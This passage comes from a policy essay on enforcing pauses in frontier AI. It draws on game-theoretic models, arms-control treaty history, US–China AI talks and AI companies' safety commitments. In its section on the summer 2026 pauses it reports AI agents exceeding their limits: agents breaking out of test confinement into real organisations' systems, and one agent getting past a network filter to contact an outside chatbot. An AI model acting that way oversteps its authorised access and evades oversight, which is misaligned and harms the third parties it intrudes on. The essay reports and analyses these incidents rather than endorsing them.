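| **Follower has as much computing power as the leader** | It cannot start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan uses a simulated reduction to lower the assumed risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent. This makes the pause more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. A follower with the leader's computing power could still join a pause if monitoring cost half as much. Month 31.8 is also the latest start of cheating that the model covers, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and a country that began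 cheating later would not catch up before the pause ended.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the figures as illustrative, and the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The 12-month catch-up time comes from a scenario. The main example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that response time also shrinks, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the pause fails at month 12.4.

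The model also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only that final level matters, the breach gains the follower nothing. But if a race is as dangerous as the scenario behind the model assumes, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart is not believable until month 6.1. The pause can then hold only until month 10.4.

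Monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating can also fail to stop it. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it within 12 months, monitors would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. Governments that feared an irrational rival, or one that misjudged its chances, would find such weak monitoring hard to accept.

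Gan leaves out false alarms and the harm that transparency can do to a country's security, which is Coe and Vaynman's main objection. If inspections also exposed secrets and so lowered each country's payoff by a fixed 0.3, a fifth of what it gains from the pause, the shortest workable window would rise to about 8.6 months, and the pause would fail around month 12 instead of month 18.9. Even when an agreement passes every test, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so a country that expects its rival to race will still race.

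The dates are less certain than the general point that a pause gets harder to enforce as chips accumulate, unless something else improves. A limit on new chips therefore seems like a natural part of any long pause. It would be expensive for the industry, but inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what the chips are doing.

### A five-year pause and how to leave it

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much longer pause, as part of what it calls Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They stop frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited data centres.

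Five years is more than three times as long as a pause can hold in Gan's main example. The problem is worse if the two countries are equal by 2035. If 12 months of progress is decisive, Gan's formula for equal rivals gives each side a window of 3.9 months after two years and about 16 days after five. This assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which makes it about a thousand times greater after five years. Under those assumptions, Plan A would need a strict limit on chips or almost immediate detection.

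Its supporters expect monitoring to be cheap. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new one. Low monitoring costs would extend the pause in Gan's model. But if the world had 20 million advanced chips, the other 1 per cent would be 200,000, nearly a hundred times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Rodriguez and Cox also write that a secret project could not keep pace with the open ones, but this is reassuring only while the open projects are advancing, which they would not be during a pause.

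Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*). This would make hidden research easier to spot, but it would also expose the secrets that Coe and Vaynman expect governments to protect and help a follower learn from the leader. In Gan's model, halving the rate of such learning lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, so more sharing would presumably shorten it. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the best blueprint so far but says its main weakness is conduct, not technology.

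Any pause also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose conditions for resuming development. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

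A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it is little evidence that development has become safe. Companies that expected the agreement to lapse could also spend its last year preparing to speed up development. A condition such as "enough progress in safety research" fits the agreement's purpose better, but governments could argue for years over whether it had been met.

Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. An open withdrawal is much less dangerous than a secret breach, since the other side doesn't have to detect it. The five-year term fits less well with Gan's results. Regular reviews that tightened detection standards as computing power grew would make the term easier to defend.

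### What a trial could measure

Much of this dispute is about quantities that nobody has measured. Friendly governments could start with a trial in which one team hid training runs among several data centres and a team of inspectors tried to find them, without knowing how many there were, if any. Organisers could record how long each discovery took, how often the inspectors accused an honest site, and what else they learned there. Officials could then practise deciding whether to respond, since any delay in deciding also leaves less time to act.

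The first trials could be small. If inspectors found three out of three hidden runs within the window, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that they would find more than a third of similar runs, just above the 32 per cent in Gan's example. Ten out of ten would raise the figure to about 74 per cent. A government trying to hide a real project would be more determined than volunteers, so later trials should let intelligence agencies do the hiding, use undeclared sites and spread the work over many small groups of chips.

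## Whether rival states have kept agreements of this kind

Trials can test how well inspectors find hidden work, but not how governments behave when real power is at stake. Earlier agreements between states are better evidence of that. The sceptics and their critics expect the record of those agreements to show different things.

If fear of falling behind drives states to race, they are likely to keep agreements that barely reduce their military power and break, or never sign, those that limit a weapon they think decisive. If rule-gaming is the main problem, states are likely to follow a treaty's wording while evading its purpose. If group loyalty is the main problem, bitter enemies are likely to reach terms only rarely. People who think restraint can serve self-interest expect even enemies to keep an agreement when both would suffer without it. On Axelrod's account, an agreement is likely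 to last as long as the victim of a breach can detect it and respond.

Mearsheimer also expects states to keep promises that suit them, so showing that states kept a treaty does not settle the argument. A case is more useful if a government gave up something it wanted and could have secretly held on to.

### What treaties achieve on average

The broadest evidence is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not.

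In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend that policymakers use enforcement, the only feature within negotiators' control that seemed able to improve the weaker kinds of treaty. But the treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slow legal processes. This gives some support to the view that talks are worthwhile even when nobody can enforce the result.

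Roughly 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers have measured the effects of only a small fraction of them, so *Lessons for COP30* mistakenly describes the study as an analysis of 250,000 agreements. The effects of arms control between two superpowers are especially hard to measure because there is no similar pair of states without a treaty to compare them with. The average also does little to explain why trade is different. One plausible reason, suggested by Axelrod's theory, is that a government can respond quickly to a broken trade promise by restoring its own tariffs.

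States can comply with a treaty and still fail to achieve its aim. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give the example of the international whaling convention, whose members kept fully to the quotas that their commission set. The whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. An AI treaty that set its limit on computing power too high could fail in the same way.

### Whether states comply because treaties require little

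The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes think nobody can prove either this claim or the realist claim that states break treaties whenever it serves their interests. They ask how a researcher would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their working assumption is that states tend to comply, which they find more useful for improving treaties.

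Chayes and Chayes give several reasons why states might keep their agreements. Governments have limited time, so officials follow an existing rule instead of recalculating its value every week. Anyone in a ministry who proposes an open violation has a lot of persuading to do. Negotiations also involve many departments and can change what a government thinks its interests are. When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, a lack of money or skills, or changed circumstances. They would respond with help, better ways to settle disputes and more openness, and would seldom use penalties.

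Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but argue that this may reflect which treaties governments choose. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes in orchestra concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect somebody to break.

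Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their main example, two states would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Longer retaliation can support deeper cuts, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty as cuts deepen.

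Some parts of arms control are easier than others. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, and both broadly complied. But the agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so each side added thousands over the following decade. Judging the agreement by compliance alone would have missed that the arsenals became far more destructive.

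This criticism seems right as a warning about compliance rates but is weaker as a prediction, because a treaty can start shallow and deepen, as the ozone agreements did. Chayes and Chayes think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, which depends on the interests it protects. A few late reports might be harmless under a fisheries treaty, but even one secret project could be unacceptable under a treaty on superintelligence.

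### Four treaties compared

Four well-known treaties differ in how much they required and how well anyone could check them.

| | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | 1988 | 1975 | 1989 | 1970 |
| **Stakes** | One class of missile, with substitutes at sea and in the air | Weapons that some armed forces thought unreliable | Shared harm, with substitutes for most uses | The most destructive weapons in existence |
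| **Parties** | Two at signing | More than 180 | Every UN member | About 190 |
| **Detection** | Inspectors until 2001, then mainly intelligence | No inspections | National reports and air sampling | Inspections of nuclear material |
| **Penalty** | The other side could withdraw | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Trade limits and loss of aid | Sanctions and sometimes force |
| **Result** | 2,692 missiles destroyed, ended in 2019 | Large secret Soviet programme | About 98% of the chemicals phased out | Nine nuclear-armed states |

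The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the best evidence that rivals can disarm. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, and it banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country lived beside a missile factory in the other and could check what left it. The Soviet Union had long resisted such inspections, so a state's refusal to accept them isn't necessarily permanent.

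Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia later developed a new cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials said Russia had tested it beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and below 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed some long-range tests from fixed launchers if the missile was not meant for use on land, so Russia could use the two sets of tests to develop a banned missile while each test appeared legal. The United States raised its concerns with Russia privately in 2013 and made them public in 2014, but did not withdraw from the treaty until August 2019. Russia denied any breach, said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of violating the treaty too.

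The history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gives some support to both optimists and sceptics about such agreements. The two superpowers kept to it for about two decades, and the problems began after inspections had ended. The United States took years to respond to a breach it had detected. It eventually withdrew, partly because China had never joined. An American admiral told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have broken the treaty's limits if China had been a member. Both superpowers also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons throughout, so neither had to rely on the treaty for its survival.

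**The Biological Weapons Convention** is the sceptics' strongest example of a broken agreement. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it seem unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme under cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. By some estimates the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height.

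In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Much stronger evidence of a biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. A violation this large is hard to explain as the kind of administrative lapse Chayes and Chayes have in mind.

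Mistrust may have helped to sustain the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their former sites in December 1991 and found none. If other Soviet officials shared that belief, inspections might have reassured them as well as exposing their own programme. Negotiators spent the late 1990s trying to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* says consensus on new obligations would still be difficult.

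**The Montreal Protocol** succeeded with many more parties. Signed in September 1987, it first required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a near-complete phase-out, with a 1996 deadline for rich countries. A fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. *Lessons for COP30* puts the worldwide reduction at 98 per cent and calls the treaty a notable exception among environmental agreements.

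The ozone treaty gives Chayes and Chayes some support. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet the 1996 deadline. Other governments responded mainly with money and supervision, and Russia ended production in 2000. There was also cheating. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced about half of the rise, and possibly more, to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. Outsiders could find the breach because the gas spread through the atmosphere, and the delay in finding it did limited damage.

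**The Non-Proliferation Treaty** was meant to limit the spread of a decisive weapon. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Many governments probably never wanted a bomb, so the treaty can't be the only reason the number is low. But Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that joining made states less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

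The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has failed in several ways. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Iraq pursued a secret programme while under inspection, and its scale emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. Other governments tried negotiation, aid and sanctions, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. States have also used force, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

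The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let only five states keep nuclear weapons, though Article VI required all parties to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed. The treaty is therefore much clearer evidence that powerful states can restrain others than that they will restrain themselves.

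### Which of these frontier AI resembles

Like the missile treaty, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would have two main parties, each able to respond to a breach. But AI, unlike missiles, has civilian customers. The superpowers also had other weapons to fall back on, whereas a government that believed superintelligence would be decisive would see no comparable substitute.

Biological research is more like AI in that the same laboratory can do harmless and dangerous work, and an accident can hurt the country that caused it. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that leaders may accept this danger in secret. Frontier AI training at least requires many specialised chips, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can use ordinary equipment.

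The ozone treaty resembles AI governance mainly in that a handful of companies dominated the industry. The largest maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, DuPont, came to support international limits. But chemical companies could sell substitutes and keep their customers, while AI developers would have to give up or delay their most valuable product, unless safer systems proved equally profitable. The harm from ozone loss was also gradual enough to allow corrections.

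Nuclear material is the closest match for chips, because both are physical inputs that a few suppliers can control and inspectors can count. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly required states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. A treaty on superintelligence would require the two leading states to hold back first, when much of the technology is already in commercial use.

These four are not a fair sample. People remember treaties with dramatic results and seldom study agreements that governments failed to sign. If rivals try to negotiate 20 limits on weapons, sign five and keep four, the compliance rate is 80 per cent, but only a fifth of the attempts produced lasting restraint. Quiet successes, such as the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents between warships at sea, also get little attention.

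The four cases still show that rivals sometimes give up weapons under inspection, and that a state can sign a treaty and cheat on a huge scale. Good detection seems to help a great deal, but the missile and North Korean cases show that someone also has to act on it.

### A cyber pledge between the same two rivals

An earlier agreement between the United States and China is closer in subject to AI than any of the four treaties. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping said that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal commercial secrets. The agreement did not provide for inspections, but the United States had been threatening sanctions. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten.

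The decline had begun in 2014, before the pledge, so American indictments and a reorganisation of China's armed forces may have contributed as much as the pledge did. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington now thinks the Obama-era cyber negotiations, among others, put American companies at a disadvantage. This belief will make it harder to win support for a new agreement, whatever its terms.

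### Talks on AI, from Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi authorised talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. American officials hoped the talks would create an emergency channel, but the meeting in Geneva in May 2024 produced none, for the reasons described earlier. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed in Peru that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting.

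Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement "a breaking of the seal". It probably required little of the United States, which had already said in 2022 that it would keep humans involved in such decisions. That made it shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, at least on the American side, but it got China to state a position on a sensitive military subject. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

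That changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Los Angeles Times reported that shared alarm over the model prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. This fits the claim that a visible danger can make rivals cooperate out of self-interest. But the trigger was a new cyber weapon that either side might face, so it may be weaker evidence of how they would respond to the more speculative danger of losing control of an AI.

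When Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September, they agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the meeting, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. The two governments published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The American text refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI, but their commitments are otherwise much the same.

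The U.S. and Chinese governments left most of the practical details for later. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A week later, the United States was still preparing to propose a notification system, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

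Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably on technical staff to run the channel. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. OpenAI's agents had recently done something similar to an Australian government health portal.

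A channel would be useful in such a case because the victim might mistake an accident for an attack, but it only works if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two governments already had a telephone link for defence officials.

### The Shenzhen meeting

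On 10 November 2026, Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed to establish the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. World Journal's Chinese-language *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* reports that his speech contained no commitment to limit AI development.

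Six days later the US Commerce Department issued the new rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times reports. On 19 November, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. In his speech at the summit there, Trump rejected both "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA.

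Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day. VOA did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. The official Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. The White House had not published its own account when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* appeared.

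The understanding is unwritten, so no text defines "major", and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Unwritten understandings are easier to reach than written ones, but they are also easier to deny. The leaders could put security matters in writing when they wanted to. At the same gathering, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement on reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

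By early December there was no clear public sign that the incident channel was working. Military contacts had increased. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But The Korea Times says work on a memorandum about preventing accidents had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. This fits Putnam's account of leaders who must bargain at home as well as abroad.

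The wider technological contest continued. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), on a German investors' site, reports that China announced export controls on some walking robots from 29 December, with restrictions on selected AI products expected to follow. It also lists AI regulation among the topics for Trump and Xi's next meeting, due in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Talks that bind nobody's development

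This record has some significance, since two rivals that distrust each other agreed to discuss shared dangers while restricting each other's trade. The Trump administration had been indifferent and seems to have agreed out of self-interest. Shared danger also helps to explain why the talks survived new chip controls. These events do not fit well with a strong version of the tribalism argument, in which suspicion prevents any agreement.

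The sceptics have a stronger case when they argue that these agreements demand little. None of them requires either country to delay a model, limit a training run or admit an inspector. Governments that intended to race as fast as possible could have signed all of them. The agreements' survival is therefore weak evidence that Washington and Beijing would keep one that meant giving up a lead.

Some analysts doubt that the United States and China will go much further soon. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an arms control treaty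 for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is more willing to talk because Trump believes America is ahead. If so, the talks could suffer as China closes the gap.

Shallow agreements can lead to deeper ones. The first ozone treaty, signed in 1985, set no limits on any chemical. Two years later governments agreed to cut the main ozone-depleting chemicals by half, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out. Nuclear arms control took much longer. The Moscow–Washington hotline was agreed in 1963, 24 years before the treaty that required missiles to be destroyed. The ozone negotiators had affordable substitutes and better evidence of harm, and AI negotiators can't yet count on either.

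The incident channel could provide a small test of whether these talks are making progress. A government that promptly reported a dangerous accident at one of its own leading laboratories would be giving its rival embarrassing and possibly useful information that it could have kept secret. A call about an attack by criminals would be weaker evidence, because it would require little of either side.

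## Whether AI companies keep the promises they help to write

AI companies have made more specific promises than the US and Chinese governments have, and outsiders have had longer to check them. In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and report what their systems could and could not do. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and assigned nobody to check compliance.

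In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the text's own words. They looked for public evidence on each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 and Apple last with 13.

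| Commitment or item | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| **Marking AI-made audio and images** | 92% | Many companies passed because they made no such models |
| **Rewards for outsiders who report flaws** | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| **Protecting model weights** | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| **Sharing information with government** | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed |

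(The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent for model weights. With eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 20.8, so the 17 per cent in its abstract must be the right figure.)

A zero means that a company published no evidence of keeping a promise, not necessarily that it broke one. A company might protect its model weights well and have good reason not to describe how. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Every company passed the item on reporting its models' capabilities, which it would presumably have done anyway to sell them. Downs and colleagues warned about this kind of shallow compliance in treaties.

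The first seven companies to sign the White House's 2023 voluntary AI commitments scored an average of 69 per cent for keeping them, judged by their public disclosures, and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues think the first group probably scored higher because the commitments suited its business better. They think it less likely that those companies kept their promises better because they were involved from the start.

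### From Seoul to the 2026 grades

Companies promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each of the eventual 20 signatories agreed to publish a safety framework and to choose its own thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

A promise to publish a document by a deadline is among the easiest to check. The deadline was February 2025, and that month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded 16 of the companies. None got more than a B-, and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), published that November, reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not kept the promise.

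The other twelve companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 51 per cent. Low scores are perhaps natural in a young industry, but a more serious problem is that the wording was often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept to it.

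Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to early June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades come from a campaign group and cover safety practice in general, so they are only a rough guide to whether companies keep promises. The index's most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold.

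### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards would achieve less once a rival's unprotected system was available. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

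That makes sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, another company protects fewer people by refusing them. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second system that might escape adds to the danger from the first.

Anthropic made a bigger change to its policy. The original, from 2023, committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

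Both companies were describing a Stag Hunt. Sceptics can fairly point out that a company that had made safety central to its identity kept an unconditional promise for only about two and a half years. But the stated reasons are weak evidence about motives, because a company that cared only about revenue would give the same explanation and would be hard to prove wrong.

Each company announced its change, so neither cheated in the ordinary sense. But when promises are conditional, one company can release all the others. If three companies each promise to keep their safeguards until a rival drops its own, the first to drop its safeguards frees the other two to do the same.

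A company can also promise to slow down on the condition that the others do. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed some version of this. The Future of Life Institute points out that their conditions were demanding, since several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, would first have to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of the three offered to go first or said what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

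### The pauses of summer 2026

The same companies then did stop some work, on their own and at some cost. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

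On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it was pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

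More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, who wanted the whole industry to pace itself, committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company and can follow what it is building. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

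| Step | Voluntary? | Costly? | Can outsiders check it? | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's August pause** | Yes, after its agents attacked another company | Weeks of training | Mostly from OpenAI's own account | Ended within weeks |
| **Anthropic's August pause** | Yes, after similar breaches | Some delay | Mostly from Anthropic's own account | Several weeks |
| **OpenAI's September pause** | Yes, after another escape | Potentially very | Mostly from OpenAI's own account | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards |
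| **Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra** | Yes | Lost or delayed sales | Yes, customers would notice a release | For as long as OpenAI chose |
| **"Pacing the Frontier"** | Yes, by employees | Little for the companies | It commits no company to anything | It asks for a lasting framework |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Yes | Outsiders see secrets | Depends on what they may report | Depends on the terms |

The pauses are evidence that AI companies sometimes give up an advantage. OpenAI delayed its most valuable products in the middle of a race, and Anthropic paused work six months after dropping its promise to do so. A written pledge to pause is evidently a poor guide to what a company will do, since a company may break its pledge or pause without one.

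But these pauses required less than a pacing agreement would. A model that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, angry customers and government action, so stopping to fix it can be in the developer's own interest. It is harder to hold back a model that works well and sells well but adds a little to a danger that everyone shares, and nothing in the summer's record shows a company doing so. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and the pressure to decide quickly would grow with every month that its rivals kept training.

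### One page, six signatures

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came at the end of this period, on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Donald Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control. Each company should:

- monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and stop them from gaining access to systems they should not enter
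- give an internal team the job of making sure these controls work
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to test them
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results

The part about access to systems directly addresses the summer's incidents, and the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Business Standard. The main improvement over the 2023 commitments is the outside auditor. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future promises be precise, suited to each company's role and open to public verification. The Accord does poorly on all three because its language is general, its commitments are the same for a chipmaker as for a model developer, and it does not require anyone to publish an audit.

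It also has no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, though it says that turning the steps into law may make sense later. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

### Why one careful company changes little

An audit can make a race safer without slowing it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much that matters, using an approach similar to his earlier model of a pause between countries. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. The race runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every scientific field. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. If no catastrophe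 occurs, a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

| | Share of computing power on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

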